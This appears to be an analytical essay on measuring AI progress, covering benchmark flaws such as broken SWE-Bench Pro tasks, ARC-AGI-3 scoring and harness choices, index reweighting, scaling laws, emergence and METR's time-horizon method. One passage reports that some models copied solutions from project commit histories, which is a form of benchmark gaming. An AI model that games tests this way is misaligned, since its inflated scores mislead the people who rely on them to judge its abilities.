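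OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

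The second sample came from the whole public set of 731 tasks, of which an automatic filter flagged 286 as potentially broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In another, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, hence OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% figure, this estimate applies to the whole public set, although neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

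The top score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with these counts. It means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 remain without the 249 that the engineers rejected, so the model must have passed at least 105 tasks they considered broken. For about 69 of the 249, the main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete fixes. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions.

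Some of these may have been lucky guesses about what the tests wanted. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Faulty and leaked tasks can lower some scores and raise others, so no single correction would repair the trend line.

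### New scoring rules and new weights

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on a level, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the benchmark score is the average over all the games.

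The result depends on which human's action count is used as the baseline. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level. On 14 April 2026, its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced a switch to the median player and an increase in the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the old cap, a player could beat the baseline easily on most levels and still score below 100% overall because of one poor level.

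Both reasons are sensible, but the change gives identical play a different score. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 15 and a model 30, the model's score rises from 11% to 25%. ARC Prize put the average effect at only about half a percentage point, but the leading models scored below 1% at the time.

The March version of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the best launch score, at 0.37%. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%. The change in the best score is too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but it has a large effect on the calculated growth, because a later score of 62.7% is 169 times 0.37% but 125 times 0.50%.

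Whoever draws the chart also has to choose where to mark human level. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% would be below human level if the mark were at 100% and above it if the mark were at 48%.

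Some benchmarks have two scores. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, has one score for full completion and another that gives credit for partial progress. A hypothetical model that completes nine of the ten steps in every task would score 0% on the first and 90% on the second. If it then learned the last step, its full-completion score would rise to 100%, but its partial score would rise by only 10 points. A chart that switched from one score to the other could show a large rise or fall even if the model's ability hadn't changed.

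Changes to a combined index are harder to follow because several can happen at once. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade answers for its Intelligence Index, which raised scores slightly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond, added two tests and gave more weight to private questions. Days later it adopted a newer version of Terminal-Bench, one of the index's tests, and replaced a banking test with one on automating business workflows.

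GPT-6 Astra came out during these changes. It scored 61 on the version of the index in use at its launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Other models' scores fell too, but by different amounts.

| Model | Before the September changes | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
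| GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |

On the older version, Astra was no better than Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. On the newer one, it was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Subtracting a constant from every old score can't reconcile the two sets of scores. Whether the index shows any progress between OpenAI's two models depends on the mix of tests Artificial Analysis chose for each version.

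### One model, two harnesses

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The first came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The second came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning between actions and summarise older material when the conversation grows too long.

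OpenAI had argued for such features in July, after Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A game screen has 64 by 64 cells, so if each cell takes about one character, the model could see only around 40 past screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

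ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort. Some of the smaller differences may be luck, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

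The main argument for the Standard harness is that if every model gets the same interface, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

Early trials gave another reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the skill evidently came from the harness. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose features are not specific to the games.

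The case for the Provider Adapter is that it tests models the way people use them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and runs them that way in its products. A harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions few customers will encounter. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation for the increase is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs confirmed that the effect is large.

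For a trend line across companies and years, the Standard harness seems the better choice, provided it stays the same. It also still separates the models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while Astra scored 54.8% at the same setting. That difference may vanish with more helpful software, since The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Provider Adapter is more useful for estimating what a customer can get from a model today. The Standard harness may also increasingly understate progress if developers keep training their models to depend on memory that it removes.

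It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, later said the correct comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in a short time.

### Why the tests keep moving

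Test makers want to tell current models apart, so they retire tasks that every model can solve and add ones that most models fail. ARC Prize says the gap it tries to measure between AI and human learning is a moving target, so its test needs new versions as models advance. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason, although it still called the test exceptional. These changes keep a leaderboard informative, but they tend to lower the top score just when models have improved.

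Developers raise scores by training models for the tests that customers and journalists watch, and they can do this without seeing any secret questions. ARC Prize describes a method that would work on its earlier puzzles. A developer has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then trains it on the successful reasoning. Millions of these puzzles would cover the possible range so densely that the model would hardly need to adapt to a new one.

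ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model used the correct colour names although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or list which colour each number represented. The trace strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it can't show how much of the score came from familiarity and how much from better reasoning.

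Harder test tasks and training on similar tasks can together make steady progress look like stagnation followed by a breakthrough. Suppose a model's general ability rises by one unit a year and the test maker raises the difficulty of the tasks by the same amount. If ability matched difficulty at the start, the logistic curve gives a score of 50% every year, so the chart shows no progress. Now suppose that in the third year the developer trains on similar tasks, which adds two units of ability on this test and nothing elsewhere. The score jumps to 88%, although general ability grew at the same rate throughout.

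### Ways to keep scores comparable

The simplest defence is to keep the tasks private and unchanged. If nobody can train on them, scores obtained years apart are at least comparable as results on the same questions. But leaving tasks unchanged also preserves their mistakes. FrontierMath kept most of its problems private, and errors in 42% of them remained until Epoch's review. Private tasks are also rarely completely secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private games through the companies' own systems. It requires them not to retain the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time.

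ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. It expects some difference, and a narrowing gap may mean that models have become familiar with the semi-private set. For ARC-AGI-3, however, the paper describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper's description. Until ARC Prize settles what difference to expect, a change in the gap will be hard to interpret.

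When a test has to change, a better remedy is to run old models on the new version. The models haven't changed, so any change in their scores beyond normal variation must come from the test. Sometimes the organisation can rescore old runs instead of repeating them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch dealt with in January 2026. For one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the answers it had stored. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, so models had to attempt a corrected version. With stored game logs, ARC Prize could also apply a new scoring formula to old runs.

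Re-running models is difficult mostly because of cost. Epoch re-ran the corrected problem only for models that had scored above 10%, which leaves the early part of the trend line uncorrected. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, even though ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run. Companies also withdraw old models, after which outsiders can't test them. Organisations that want a long series would do well to re-run a few models from different years at each revision, while those models are still available.

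Overlapping versions serve a similar purpose. The organisation reports each new model's results on both the old test and the new one for a while. ARC Prize now does this with its two harnesses, and will label and publish both results. The overlap has to include several models because a change can affect their scores by different amounts. The September changes to the Artificial Analysis index, for example, moved scores by between 8 and 14 points. METR faces the same problem when it revises its timed tasks, and so does Epoch when it adds benchmarks to its combined index.

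Publishing revision notes is the easiest remedy. The notes show readers where to break the trend line, though they can't make old and new scores comparable. Epoch, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis all publish dated notes that list the main changes. But one passage in ARC Prize's revised paper still gives the second-best player as the official baseline, even though ARC Prize has switched to the median.

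Scores in launch announcements are less reliable. Fortune found, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

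## Which trends have proved predictable: training loss and benchmark forecasts

Language models have a more basic measure of performance than benchmark scores, and it comes from the way developers train them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and log loss measures how badly it predicts:

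loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token), averaged over all tokens in a test text

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 25% the loss is 1.39, and at 1% it is 4.61. The average of these three losses is 2.23, the same as if the model had guessed each time among about nine equally likely tokens.

Log loss has an exact unit, the nat, and a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every token with certainty. But hardly anyone could say what a model with a loss of 2.0 can do that a model with a loss of 2.1 can't. Losses are also comparable only if the models predict the same text and divide it into tokens the same way.

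### A regular trend in an obscure unit

The regularity of the trend makes up for some of this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Loss fell as a power law of model size, of the amount of training data and of compute, the number of calculations used in training. For compute, with the model size well chosen, they found

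loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

With such a small exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and some of the lines extended over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues expected the lines to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into the formula and fitted it to more than 400 models:

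loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text can usually continue in more than one sensible way. The other letters are fitted constants.

The two groups disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had trained every run with the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. This made short runs look worse than they could have been. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, a model with four times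 as many parameters, and clearly outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

The straight-line trend from 2020 described models trained in one particular way, and a better training method achieved lower loss with the same compute. The constants in the newer formula are uncertain too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind it and challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

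OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test than fitting a curve to finished runs. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, without using partial results from GPT-4's own run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate. It published the forecast only together with the result, so outsiders have to trust its account of the timing.

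Researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental settings. Extrapolation therefore depends on future models resembling past ones, and developers have already changed their aims. About 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train smaller models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Training after pretraining can also raise task scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), and a chart of pretraining loss would not show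 those gains.

### Ten correct steps

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know what the model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any wrong step spoils the answer, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Expected errors in ten steps | Chance that all ten are right |
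|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, the model's error rate halves and its success rate triples. Improvements at lower levels of accuracy are almost invisible. Two models that get each step right 30% and 50% of the time would both almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 such problems. Someone who watched only the test score would see no progress for several generations of models, and then a sudden rise.

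Forecasters can in principle predict a jump in a test score from a model's accuracy per step, but a small error in the per-step estimate becomes a large error in the predicted score. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step and the model gets 90%, the predicted score on ten-step problems will be about 25 points too high. This calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. In practice they aren't, since a model may notice a mistake and go back, or build on it and make others.

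### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On an arithmetic test that included sums of three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scored far above chance. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but PaLM, trained with about five times the compute, scored above chance.

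In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. They argued that, as in the ten-step example, the chance of getting a whole sequence of tokens exactly right rises abruptly even when the loss per token falls smoothly.

They tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring an exact match, the same answers showed smooth improvement. When they kept the exact-match rule but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities others had found in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model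 assigns the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. This share would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the tasks without a jump used the same rules.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured log loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they did not think harsh scoring fully explained emergence, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the answer does not consist of many steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A rise in the probability of the correct option from 24% to 26% can be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. When they instead scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

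Some abrupt changes remained even on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models were trained on addition from different random starting points, and their results on longer sums fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. Chance partly decided which models learned the skill well, so a single training run at each size could make a gradual change in the odds of learning it look like a sharp threshold.

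The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic and many other published cases, but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same view, and adds that researchers have seen sharp transitions inside models during single training runs. A jump caused by exact-match scoring is also real for a user who needs the complete answer, because the system goes from useless to useful over a short range of loss. The mirage argument is useful in practice because a finer measure can show progress before the test score moves, although it doesn't show when the score will move. Wei and colleagues could not predict the scale of emergence from the loss on their six tasks.

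### Predictable averages, erratic tasks

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because sharp rises at different points blend into a smoother curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, measured the difference using 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, and used an S-shaped curve to relate loss to benchmark score. He fitted the curve without the most capable models, then checked how well it predicted their scores.

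Owen (2024) found that forecasts for models with ten times the compute were typically off by 6 percentage points for average scores and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on individual tasks varied widely. More than half were below 10%, but a few were very large. The method also required models that had already made some progress on the test, because low scores alone weren't enough to predict how steeply scores would rise.

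Multiple-choice scores were among the hardest to predict. One reason is that they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options as well as on how much it gives the right one, so a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one 30%. It scores a point if the wrong ones get 23% or 24% each, but nothing if one of them gets 35%.

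*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictability. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough with falling loss to fit a simple curve. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed noise or no trend. Small changes in the setup also affected the results. For one question-answering task, measuring loss on web text instead of program code changed which of two training datasets looked better. One commonsense test had an irregular trend in one project and a regular trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

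Lourie and colleagues used models and results from two earlier projects, so 39% is not a general rate for AI benchmarks. Some of the irregularity came from limited data. One task appeared to have no trend in one project, whose models all had similar losses, but a trend was visible in the other, whose models had a wider range of losses.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which loss tracked capability across changes in model size, design and tokenisation, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) emphasises that models trained on different data with the same compute can get different task results. A company that scales up one training recipe can therefore often predict its next model's performance quite well. The same curves are less reliable for outsiders comparing companies, because each company's data is secret and changes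 over time.

Better statistics may recover some of the lost accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss discards useful detail because it can hide gains on some tokens and setbacks on others. Its neural network, trained to forecast task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, predicted 44% better than the usual S-shaped curves over 66 tasks. But this method doesn't give a simple law that a reader could draw as a line on a chart.

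Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to compare models across companies without knowing the details of their training. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for a few dimensions that could summarize them. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

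Ruan and colleagues used these dimensions to predict results on harder tests. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted GPT-4's performance on tests where a model has to act over many steps. With their method, several supposedly emergent abilities also followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from small models. However, the method requires the new model's scores on simpler benchmarks. It can therefore save expensive testing once a model exists, but it can't be used to predict when such a model will arrive.

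### A good fit and a good forecast

GPT-4 was already public when Ruan and colleagues predicted its results, so this was a back-test, in which a curve is fitted without some of the known results and then checked against them. Back-testing is a better check than measuring how closely a curve fits all the data, but researchers still know roughly what the results were and can choose a method that would have predicted them. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted curves in advance and committed to checking them against later models.

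*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a method's fit to past data can differ from the accuracy of its forecasts. It compares six ways to predict the best benchmark scores from training compute or release date. Two predict the score directly. The other four first predict a general rating, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The rating is either Elo, based on users' preferences between pairs of answers, or a summary of other benchmarks like Ruan and colleagues' first dimension. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models, tested it on newer ones and repeated this as the data grew. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points, calculated with a formula that gives large misses more weight.

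| Intermediate rating | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In every pairing, a straight line from compute or date to the rating explained at least 91% of the variation in the leading models' ratings, but forecasting from compute through Elo still had a typical error of almost 20 points. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the data covered only 38 models and the test counted only models that led the field at release.

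The hardest test of a forecasting method is predicting results that don't yet exist. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. However, OpenAI had avoided pass rates of zero by using only problems that even its small models sometimes solved, and the logarithm of a pass rate behaves much like log loss. This therefore doesn't show that ordinary percentage scores are equally predictable.

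Human forecasters have done worse. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict the best scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked AI experts for forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Pimpale and colleagues estimated Elo from release date, and the score from Elo, to predict what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be in January 2026.

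| Benchmark and target date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts' median) | 33% (GPT-5.2, on one problem set) |

The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, where the best score was only 6.9% when the contest began. This fits Owen's finding about low starting scores. The forecasters expected the score to less than double, but the gain in log-odds was about four times what they expected. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems posed a similar difficulty, although a score on one set of problems may not carry over exactly to another. On MMLU, where the models were already well above chance, the forecasters were off by 10 points.

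The fitted curve erred in the other direction, with a forecast for SWE-bench Verified that was 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it might be too low, because it left out the recent gains from letting models think longer. Their method assumed that a model could reach 100%, but OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could legitimately reach only about 84%, so faulty tasks may explain part of the error. Four results are too few to tell whether people or fitted curves forecast better, and the people faced some of the harder questions.

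### Compute or calendar date

A forecast from compute estimates what a model trained with ten times the compute could do, but forecasters must still predict when a company will train one. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. Owen's error of 6 points therefore applies to a forecast some years ahead, if only compute changes.

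A model's benchmark score usually depends on more than its training compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, which beat the contest's forecast and was more than 7 points above Gopher's score, although the two models had used the same training compute. A curve based on training compute alone would have predicted the same score for both. It would also leave out the effects of better data, training after pretraining and longer thinking at the time of use.

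A forecast based on release date reflects all of these at once. That is probably why date predicted better than compute in both of Pimpale and colleagues' comparisons that used an intermediate rating, although compute did slightly better without one. Release dates are also public, whereas developers of leading models now rarely publish their training compute. But dates don't cause progress, so forecasts based on them, including extrapolations of METR's time horizon, assume that spending, data and research ideas will keep arriving at their past pace. If investment fell by half, a forecaster using a compute curve would know which input to change, while a trend line based on dates would continue upwards as before.

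## Human working time as the unit

Training loss follows a regular trend, but its unit means little to most people. METR started with a unit everybody knows, the time a skilled person needs for a piece of work, and then looked for a trend. Kwa, West and colleagues presented the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025 and later revised the paper. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, so the model's own speed doesn't affect it.

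### Three sets of tasks

METR's first task suite has 170 tasks from three sources.

| Task set | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a small program of commands (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from sample files (56 minutes) |
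| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that stand for tokens (8 hours) |

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a model can do them by typing text and commands. METR wanted most HCAST tasks to call for economically useful skills, and it wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing how any model did on them. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models failed, but METR did not select its tasks that way. At least one person has completed each task, so none is impossible.

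The success rates show why METR needed more than one set.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

GPT-4 scored near the maximum on SWAA, and the models before it scored near zero on HCAST. No model in the table has a middling score on both, so the scores alone could hardly show how much harder HCAST is. Human working time puts the tasks in both sets on one scale, where a 20-second task and a 10-minute task can be compared whether or not any model can do them.

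### Timing the people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks, with a timer that stopped as soon as they chose an answer. The three sets together took more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Rein told Filan that timing people on HCAST alone cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly a few hundred thousand.

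METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which means multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 20, 30 and 120 minutes, the ordinary average is 57 minutes and the geometric mean is 42. Rein explained that some people take many times longer than others, and METR did not want one slow attempt to dominate the estimate.

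METR leaves out failed attempts because they are hard to interpret. A person may fail because METR misjudged their expertise, their equipment broke, or they got bored. The bonuses could also encourage people to give up early and move to a task they were more likely to finish. A success shows that somebody with the right background can do the task in that time. But leaving out failures probably makes some hard tasks look too short. If one expert finishes in two hours and four others give up after six, METR counts the task as two hours long. Rein acknowledged that failures contain information about difficulty, but thought METR would need many more attempts per task to use it well.

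Some of the times are estimates or conventions, not measurements. For 21 HCAST tasks METR had no usable successful attempt, so researchers estimated the time from similar tasks and less formal trial runs. Rein thought that one of these tasks was to find two inputs with the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, which turns data into a short fingerprint. The RE-Bench tasks had no natural finishing time because METR had asked people to get the best result they could. METR therefore set the length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

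The unit is based on how long qualified people take, so it ignores how rare their qualifications are. Filan raised this as a problem, noting that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who know how, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Other benchmarks already contain questions that fewer and fewer people can answer, and models do very well on them. Yet the same models can win at olympiad mathematics and struggle with a task slightly harder than booking a flight. He hoped that human time, with expertise factored out, would better track the number of actions a task requires, and therefore a model's ability to carry work through. He called this speculative, and METR had found the number of actions difficult to measure directly.

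### From test runs to a horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Most models used the same simple harness, which let them run commands and Python code, but o1 and o1-preview got different ones because they had trouble using tools. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the harness, so METR assumed it would fail every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This assumption seems safe, since the much stronger GPT-3 failed them all.

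Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, so a model that gets most of the way there is scored as a failure. METR also gives less weight to similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. Each task in a group of n has a weight of 1/√n, so four similar tasks together count as two.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

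P(success) = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

- P(success) is the model's chance of completing the task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon.
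- logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the S-shaped curve from the earlier examples.

The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the curve gives 50%. The horizon is therefore the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 in the original study. Suppose a model has that slope and a horizon of 60 minutes. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the model's chance of success is logistic(0.6 × 2), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is logistic(−0.6 × 2), or 23%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

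The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The logistic function reaches 80% at x = 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3 doublings. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives the model's 80% horizon, about 12 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be only about 18 seconds. Kwa and colleagues warn that measuring such high success rates would require a very large set of tasks, almost none of them faulty, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to pull a model's score below 99%.

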